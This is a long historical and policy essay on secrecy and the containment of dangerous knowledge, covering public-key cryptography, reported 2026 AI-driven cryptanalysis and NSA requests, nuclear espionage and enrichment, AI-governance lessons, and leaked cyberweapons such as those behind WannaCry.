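Cryptography had no equivalent of Restricted Data, and for decades the government hardly needed one, because intelligence agencies employed most people who did advanced work on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Diffie and Hellman described systems in which the key for encrypting could be public, because decrypting required a separate key that only the recipient had.

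Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a practical system in 1977, which became known as RSA. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n, along with another number, e. The sender writes the message as a number, m, and calculates

c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient recovers the message with

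m = cᵈ mod n

where d is a private number chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will work. The message 4 becomes 4³ mod 33, or 31, and 31⁷ mod 33 is 4 again. Anyone who can split n into p and q can calculate d. That is easy for 33 but extremely hard for the numbers in common use, which have more than 600 digits.

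The NSA read foreign governments' messages, so it had good reason to dislike strong codes that anyone could use. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing work on such codes might break arms export rules. Hellman still presented his group's results at a conference that October. He gave his students' talks himself because Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect the students.

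Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, and violators face up to two years in prison. In spring 1978 it issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

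Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said he would like authority over cryptography similar to the Energy Department's authority over atomic research. Congress did not grant it, so he negotiated. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a panel member, dissented. Like Szilard's arrangement, voluntary review could restrain only people who agreed to it, and academic cryptography continued to grow.

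The NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, had tried complete secrecy. GCHQ's James Ellis showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method essentially the same as RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another that Diffie and Hellman would publish in 1976. GCHQ told the NSA but did not reveal the work publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Despite the secrecy, open researchers reached Cocks's result about four years after he did, and GCHQ made little practical use of its lead.

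### Unpublished weaknesses in 2026

Almost fifty years after the first secrecy orders, AI companies began finding mathematical weaknesses in codes, and they published the first major results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that one of the company's models developed, each for about $100,000. The first, against a proposed digital signature system called HAWK, cut the work needed to break its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The second was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher.

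Neither result threatened a system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the other attack worked on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needed 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, an impossible number. The researchers told HAWK's designers in June and consulted the US government before they published everything. They ended by asking what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences.

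On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said in a notice that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

*The New York Times* reported the next day that the NSA had gone further in private. Its sources said the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their research on the subject, and wanted any later work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

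*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 6 December, added that at least three companies had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

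*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an NSA statement that the agency "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Officials said they were helping the companies protect their models, research and staff from foreign spies. In the quoted statement, the agency neither confirmed nor denied a request to pause, and it could have asked for a halt in one narrow field without thinking that it was slowing technology in general.

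The companies gave their own account in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. They did not mention a pause but said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

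They took this argument from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports withholding details while engineers repair the systems at risk. But she argues that people trust codes because experts have spent decades trying to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay within one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

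The joint statement contains good evidence for her second point, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months. GCHQ's secret lasted about four years, when far fewer researchers were working in the field. Others with similar models will probably find the same weaknesses, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do.

The case for a pause depends on how a stolen result could be used. A spy who copied the implosion design still had to deliver it to a country that could make plutonium. Somebody who stole a method for breaking codes would need only computers, though perhaps a great many of them. The thief could also use it on old messages, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Cryptographers often express the problem with a rule proposed by the mathematician Michele Mosca. Data is at risk if

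x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to move to safer codes and z is how long it will be before an adversary can break the present ones. For medical records that must stay private for ten years, on a system that needs one more year to upgrade, any attack within 11 years comes too soon. A pause might increase z slightly, if the rivals are not close behind. The companies have more control over y. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

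Neither the government nor the companies could hide everything while telling people to change their codes. Like Hiroshima, the announcement revealed to rivals that the problem had a solution. It also narrowed the search. Anthropic and OpenAI said the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, which points to the older public-key systems. Tsai quotes a more direct statement from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method, was affected.

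Vague warnings also alarmed the public. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against some post-quantum codes, and rumours spread that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge the danger and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. One US official told people they did not need to hoard food. Publishing the methods would have cleared up the confusion, but it would also have let attackers use them before the upgrades were finished.

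### Could the United States classify AI research?

A request to pause has no legal force, and some people want the government to have more power. Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined whether American courts would allow a law that classified AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. They think it could be done, but only with difficulty.

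The main obstacle is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts call a ban on publication a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government can overcome that presumption only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met this standard, but the case is a weak precedent because it ended without a ruling on appeal. Mark and Scher expect the courts to protect academic AI research. They think research inside companies would probably be protected too, though perhaps less strongly.

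Whether the government can restrict publication also depends on what is being published. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court and then an appeal court sided with him, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law is still unsettled. Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms used to train an AI model are probably protected speech, because people write and discuss them. Model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, probably are not, because nobody uses them to communicate with other people.

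It would therefore be easier to require government approval before a company releases a model than to forbid a scientist to describe how it works. An approval system would have procedural safeguards, and courts are more tolerant of such systems than of outright bans. Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such broad powers under existing laws. Mark and Scher also worry that agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

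Even a valid law would be awkward to enforce. Prosecutors seldom bring cases over leaked Restricted Data because they may have to reveal more secrets in court. A trial of Theodore Hall would likewise have exposed the Venona decrypts. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the material was Restricted Data, but prosecutors used the espionage laws instead of those covering Restricted Data.

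A method for breaking widely used codes would come closer to meeting the legal standard than most AI research, because the harm is easy to describe. But on 2 December American officials said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". To block publication in court, they would have had to persuade a judge that publishing the methods would create one. They avoided having to prove this by asking the companies to stop. The First Amendment does not prevent a company from agreeing to keep quiet, though officials may not use threats to make it agree. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models after largely secret reviews. If that is correct, a company that depends on those reviews may find the government's requests hard to refuse.

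## Estimating how much time secrecy and material controls bought

Keeping a discovery quiet can only delay rivals, since somebody else will usually make it in the end. The time that containment buys is easy to confuse with the time that leaks lose:

time bought by containment = actual date of the rival's bomb − its date if the first country had hidden and withheld nothing

time lost to leaks = date of the rival's bomb if nothing had leaked − its actual date

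Estimates of what the atomic spies achieved measure only the time lost to leaks, so they don't tell us how much time the United States gained from the secrets it kept.

Only the actual dates are on record. Ord lists them for the first five nuclear powers:

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
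| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The date of the first Soviet fusion test is uncertain because the 1953 test got most of its energy from fission. CIA historians counted it as a fusion test, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes their remark that it came "a scant nine months" after the American one.

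These gaps reflect more than secrecy. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Groves had tried to hide everything from the Soviet Union, yet Britain took three years longer than the Soviet Union to test a bomb. France tested a fission bomb four years before China but a fusion bomb a year after it. Money, urgency and when each government decided to build the weapons also affected the timing.

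### What Washington expected

Predictions made at the time may not offer a better baseline. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and Truman thought it would never match the American achievement. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but admitted that this was "at best educated guesswork".

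More analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible". The analysts repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that they repeated mid-1953 again in September, after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

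Fay (2014) objects that historians treat these papers as failed predictions when intelligence estimates are not meant to predict. The objection is a fair defence of the range given in 1946, but it is less convincing for an estimate that named a most probable date and missed by almost four years.

The estimates are also a poor baseline because the analysts expected a late Soviet bomb largely on the belief that Western controls on uranium and equipment were working. Using their dates to show how well the controls worked, or how badly spies undermined them, would therefore be circular.

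### What spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Ord reports that estimates of the time saved by spying usually fall between one and two years. On those estimates, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without spying between August 1950 and August 1951, giving the United States a lead of five to six years. That range fits the more cautious Western forecasts, such as British intelligence's expectation of a Soviet bomb by January 1951. But the analysts' forecast of mid-1953 was almost two years later than even August 1951, so spying explains only part of their mistake.

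The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes. He based it mainly on the Soviet programme learning about plutonium from spies in March 1943, when it would otherwise have had to wait until the United States published its own account of the project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. His estimate therefore assumes that, without spies, the United States would still have published the report and shown at Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Complete silence would presumably have delayed the Soviet Union longer, but no government could have used the bomb and kept it secret. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the report's critics were more right than wrong to fear that even a general outline would save a rival time.

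Rhodes's figure also depends on 29 months of early knowledge being worth about two years of progress. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and Stalin gave it priority only in 1945. A much larger team starting in August 1945 might have done the same work in less time. But the early news corrected a serious mistake. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, were evenly mixed. They had calculated in 1940 that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. When spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, the physicists looked at other layouts and almost immediately found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice.

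A third assumption concerns what the Soviet programme was waiting for. A bomb needs both a design and the metal, so

date of the bomb = the later of (date the design is ready, date the plutonium is ready)

If the plutonium would not have been ready until mid-1949, a stolen blueprint that brought the design forward from 1948 to 1946 would have reassured the designers but saved no time. Stolen advice on reactors could speed up the whole programme because it helped to produce the plutonium sooner. This is why Rhodes gives more weight to a few facts about plutonium in 1943 than to the detailed bomb design of 1945, even though the design is the more famous theft.

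Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology at Edinburgh, put less weight on stolen documents of any kind. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they pointed out that Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, had Stalin's full support and set out simply to copy the Trinity bomb. They still took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, partly because producing plutonium was hard in a country devastated by war, but also because the documents left many practical problems of bomb design unsolved.

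None of these writers estimates how much time containment bought, but a rough figure is possible. Groves took charge in September 1942, and the Trinity test followed 34 months later. If the United States had published every document in August 1945, and Soviet engineers had then needed the same 34 months, they would have tested a bomb in June 1948. They actually tested one in August 1949, so containment bought about 14 months. The true figure could be smaller, because the Soviet Union was poorer and in ruins, or larger, because engineers following instructions would not have needed to build three kinds of enrichment plant to find out which worked best. It would be hard to argue for the ten or twenty years that Groves thought he had.

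### Buying up the uranium

Even a country that learned every secret would still need uranium. During the war the United States and Britain began buying the world's supply through a joint body, the Combined Development Trust. By the end of the war they controlled about 90 percent of the high-grade ore, which Steury defines as ore that is at least half uranium. When the Soviet Union, then a wartime ally, formally asked for a kilogram of purified uranium, American officials sent some they had deliberately left impure. From 1946 Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help process uranium.

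Soviet miners had to work with ore that often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Producing a ton of uranium takes 100 tons of ore at 1 percent, compared with two tons of high-grade ore. The extra digging and refining required money and labour, which Stalin was prepared to spend, and the refined metal was just as good. The American plutonium programme had used about 500 tonnes of uranium to make several bombs, and the world has far more than that in poor ore. Ord concludes that control of the supply could never have lasted.

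The plutonium route helped the Soviet programme because it avoided isotope separation, the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project. A programme limited to uranium-235 would have needed scarce uranium and enormous separation plants, whereas a lattice reactor could run on ordinary refined uranium. The leaks therefore weakened the ore policy as well as the secrecy. By February 1945 a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, had also told Moscow that its allies were cornering the ore market, which gave Stalin evidence that they were already working against him.

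Denial did delay the Soviet programme somewhat. Igor Kurchatov, who led it, said that a stock of uranium Soviet troops found in defeated Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. If one find could save a year, a shortage of uranium must have been holding up the reactor. Nobody seems to have worked out how much time free access to good ore would have saved, but it was probably a year or two at most, since the whole programme took only four.

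The policy also misled the people who had adopted it. In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant had begun making very pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to produce uranium metal, and so much of it had no other plausible use. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

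American analysts calculated that the calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union could match the entire supply of the American plutonium programme in less than a year. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that this seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed the idea because, according to prewar geological surveys, the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a project of that size. They had no direct evidence of the deposits that Soviet miners were already working in the Urals.

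Analysts later relied less on the surveys, but their forecast barely changed. In a July 1949 estimate, also published by the National Security Archive, they thought the Soviet Union had probably accumulated 1,325 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about twice as much uranium as the American plutonium programme had used. They also had signs of a finished plutonium extraction plant. They still put the earliest date for a bomb at mid-1950, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

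### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, tested how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs still gave. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from Illinois, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any of the unknown number of countries that might follow. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records of the experiment, with most of the technical detail blacked out.

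The two were to avoid all secret information and produce a weapon powerful enough to affect a small country's foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's library and computers, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's expression might have told them whether an idea was right. They needed security clearances to read what they wrote, because all of it counted as Restricted Data.

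Their imaginary country could afford only one kind of bomb material. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, although they thought they could have designed a uranium gun much sooner. Implosion offered a larger yield for the material and more room for later improvement. They also admitted it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers said a real government might care more about quick results.

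The managers had allowed a year, but the work took three. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966. Because they worked part-time, the total effort came to three person-years. After a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, they spent months briefing officials around the country before anyone told them whether they had succeeded. Their bomb would have had an explosive force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck, and the drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to use.

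This is strong evidence that by 1967 secrecy about the basic design delayed a new weapons programme very little. A country starting then could expect a tiny team to produce a design in about three years, and it would need at least that long to build a reactor and plants. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the designers knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. No later secrecy could remove those advantages.

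James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have achieved this result, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three noted "possible security leaks" in the open literature and at the laboratory. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. Above all, they never had to build anything. Making 50 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about eight bombs like the one at Trinity, would have needed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million. Running them would have taken several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and some $10 million a year.

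### What a blueprint leaves out

Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring real understanding was much harder. MacKenzie and Spinardi later made this point central to their argument. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so copy, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which no one learns from a list of instructions.

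If building bombs depends on such skills, a country can have the documents and still spend years learning, and it can also lose the ability later. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would have partly uninvented the bomb, and anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat something like the original invention. The designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and many were retiring.

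Britain is a better test of this argument than the Soviet Union. Some of its scientists had worked on the Trinity bomb, so they brought home experience as well as information. British attempts to copy the bomb still took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended in a noticeably different design. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad in the 1980s and then needed time to learn how to run it. By the time it was defeated in the Gulf War, it had not worked out how to produce bomb material or design a weapon.

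However, the time a programme took is an imperfect measure of how much tacit knowledge mattered, because a programme may also be slow for lack of money, uranium or political support. Britain, for example, was short of money after the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, which is consistent with the Nth Country Experiment. The need for tacit knowledge probably slowed casting, machining and plutonium production more than design on paper, so it added a barrier to the stages that were already the most expensive.

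### Centrifuges that small teams could build

For uranium-235, the large plant itself was the main obstacle, until engineers found a way to make it small. The main wartime plant at Oak Ridge pumped a gaseous compound of uranium through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and get through slightly more often. Their masses are 349 and 352 units, so each barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most

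√(352 / 349) = 1.0043

which is less than half a percent. To get from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235, the ratio has to rise about 1,240 times. That takes at least 1,660 barriers in a row.

A centrifuge spins the gas in a fast-turning cylinder, and the heavier molecules collect near the wall. The factor is now

exp(Δm × v² / 2RT)

where Δm is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule, v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At 300 metres a second and room temperature this comes to about 1.056, or more than 5 percent at a time, so some 130 steps would do. Circulating the gas up and down inside the cylinder improves the result further. A real plant runs many machines side by side at each step, but it uses far less electricity than the wartime plant.

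By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year, according to R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department on proliferation (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million, a third of what the Nth Country designers had estimated for their plutonium plants half a century earlier.

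Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* traces the American policy of denying centrifuges to other countries from 1954, when an American diplomat reported on Brazil's secret interest in them. From 1960 the United States had an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology classified. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, still stole it, and it later spread to Iran and North Korea.

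Kemp thinks most countries did not need to steal centrifuge technology. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that Kemp's study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his main finding that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal staff and technical resources. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help, and that a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect. Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. On this view, export controls bought perhaps two or three decades, then stopped working because ordinary factories had become capable of making the same basic machine.

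The cases that worry governments most fit this account less well. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all benefited from Khan's theft, so the barrier may have mattered to them. Kemp acknowledges that Libya failed because its government was bad at running research, and that Iraq may have failed for the same reason. Export controls can make the weaknesses of a badly run programme worse.

Kemp's evidence also weakens the case that secrecy and export controls explain the slow spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. But some countries could have built a bomb and chose not to, and their restraint is not evidence that containing the technology worked. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges and never built a bomb, and most of the other countries on Kemp's list stopped short too. Building one would have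 put their alliances, their trade and a treaty at risk.

### Controlling mines and plants instead of knowledge

Some American officials had concluded as early as 1946 that secrecy would not hold. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, headed a committee on international control, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its technical advisers. Oppenheimer was the most influential of these advisers. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 took it as given that other countries' scientists would work out how to build a bomb. It argued that a treaty banning bombs and providing for inspections would not be enough, because power stations and weapons programmes need the same mines and much the same plants. A country could run a plant lawfully for years and then decide to build bombs, so inspectors would have to guess its intentions.

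The advisers wanted a violation to be easier to detect than a country's intentions. Every route to a bomb began with uranium or thorium and passed through a few very large plants. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries free to do the safe work. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a country seizing those on its own soil would alert everyone else and gain no great advantage. The scheme made good sense when an enrichment plant employed thousands of people, but it would have been much harder to enforce against a plant the size of a school cafeteria.

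Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea to the United Nations that June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which neither the Soviet Union nor any other great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and negotiations soon deadlocked.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, says the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviets believed it would make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory while only the Americans had bombs and the experience of building them. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once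 each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

American expectations about lead time made a compromise less likely. If Groves was right that the lead would last 20 years, the United States had little reason to offer Stalin better terms. Stalin already had the Trinity design and a reactor programme, which gave him little incentive to settle for less. The American monopoly lasted only three years after Baruch's speech.

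### How fast key ideas leak

Ord concludes from this history that research on AI safety and control has to go on alongside the development of AI. Some people have suggested building more capable AI first and leaving most of that research until just before AI reaches human-level general intelligence. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be just behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

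The dates in Ord's own account allow a check on the range:

| Idea | First group had it | Soviet Union had it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor can run on natural uranium in a lattice | July 1939 | March 1943 | 3 years 8 months |
| Plutonium would work in a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | 2 years 10 months |
| British case that a bomb was feasible | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Implosion as the main plutonium design | July 1944 | October 1944 to March 1945 | 3 to 8 months |

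The first two gaps are well outside the range. Both ideas date from before the Soviet Union had a useful source inside the British or American programme. Later ideas got out within months, and Fuchs passed on a description of the Trinity bomb in June 1945, before it was tested. Two years therefore looks too short for a group with no spies and too long for a group that already has some.

Other countries could discover a secret independently as well as steal it. The Americans thought of the plutonium bomb in May 1940, German physicists in July, and the British early in 1941. Even perfect American security would have kept the idea from Germany for only two months.

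The harder step in Ord's argument is from leaked ideas to rivals who are just behind. A rival's delay has two parts:

lead time = time for the idea to leak + time for the rival to put it to use

For the Trinity design, the first part was negative and the second was about four years, nearly all of it spent getting uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. Ord's conclusion follows only if the second part is short. It might be short for a rival that already has the computers, data and skilled staff to try a new training method within a week of hearing about it. A rival without them would be in a position more like the Soviet Union's in 1945. Tacit knowledge could add to the delay, since much of what a good research group knows about which experiments are worth running has never been written down.

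Ord raises a different objection, that only the Soviet Union spied so well, and that it had an existing network and many sympathisers to recruit. He grants there is "definitely something" to this. But he guesses that spying will keep working for those who choose to use it, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did. A company in peacetime would also find it harder than Groves did to read its employees' letters.

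A better argument for Ord's conclusion does not depend on how fast ideas leak. A leader that leaves safety until a pause near the end has to know how far ahead it is, and the United States did not know. Its analysts had experience of the Manhattan Project and a source inside the calcium plant, but anyone who relied on their July 1948 estimate would have expected the monopoly to last five more years, when it lasted only 14 more months.

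## Guarding software that can be copied: cyberweapons and AI model weights

The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after stealing a bomb design, but a thief who copies a computer program needs no scarce material and can often use the program the same day. The original stays where it was, so the theft can't be detected by taking inventory, as missing plutonium can. Nobody can recall a leaked program either, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

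The owner of a stolen cyberweapon has one remedy that a bomb designer lacks, which is to warn the company whose software the weapon exploits. Cyberweapons rely on mistakes in other software. If the company releases a correction, called a patch, the stolen program stops working on computers where people have installed it. This helps only if the owner notices the theft in time.

### Cyberweapons that got out

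Stuxnet, the first famous cyberweapon, sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, in Iran. *Ghost hackers* (2026) describes it as an American and Israeli attack of 2007, though neither government has admitted responsibility. The plant's control computers had no connection to the internet, so the program had to spread by itself between machines, and it spread beyond Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. By the end of September, the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

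Stuxnet's developers built in two limits. The program did damage only where it found the specific equipment used at Natanz, and it stopped spreading after a date in June 2012. The first limit seems to have held, since nobody has reported wrecked machinery anywhere else. But the developers couldn't keep how the program worked secret. Within months, analysts had taken it apart and published their findings, and criminals were exploiting one of the software flaws it had revealed.

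The NSA lost far more in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The group advertised an auction and asked for at least a million bitcoin. The auction was probably a ruse, because the group later gave many of the tools away.

Investigators have never established how the tools got out. A Reuters report in Fortune (2016) said they suspected that an NSA operative had carelessly left tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. A year later, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, described evidence that made this explanation look too simple. The leak included three complete tool kits, which an insider could have carried out on a memory stick, and slide presentations, which a careless hacker would have had no reason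 to leave on a remote machine. One contractor had much of the same material at home, but officials did not believe he had deliberately supplied it. None of the leaked files dated from after 2013, so the theft may have happened up to three years before the first release.

One of the tools attacked Microsoft Windows. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the NSA had used the tool for five years and, after learning of the theft, reportedly warned Microsoft but not the public. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The US government later blamed North Korea.

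Windows users therefore had 59 days to install the patch. The English health service's computer agency had sent critical alerts in March and April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*. The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together'* reports that WannaCry still disrupted at least 81 health trusts and caused an estimated 19,494 appointments to be cancelled. The National Audit Office (2017), which audits British public spending, called the attack relatively unsophisticated and said basic precautions would have prevented the disruption.

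According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, a more destructive attack that June using the same NSA tool, cost more than $10 billion. The leak also harmed the NSA, which had to replace much of its arsenal. The agency questioned and suspended staff in a search for the culprit, while experienced people left for better-paid jobs in private security.

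Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that governments should not stockpile software flaws at all (Fortune, 2017). The NSA replied that it shared more than 90 percent of the flaws it found with the companies concerned. This is weak reassurance, because the agency kept the most valuable flaws and the WannaCry attack used just one of them.

The CIA did not notice the theft of its hacking tools until WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken them about a year earlier. Because the network did not monitor what its users did, investigators could say only that the employee had copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The network met all the agency's security requirements at the time, even though staff shared administrators' passwords, nothing effectively stopped them from copying files to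 removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were open to every user.

The public knows these details because the report became evidence in a court case over the stolen tools. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

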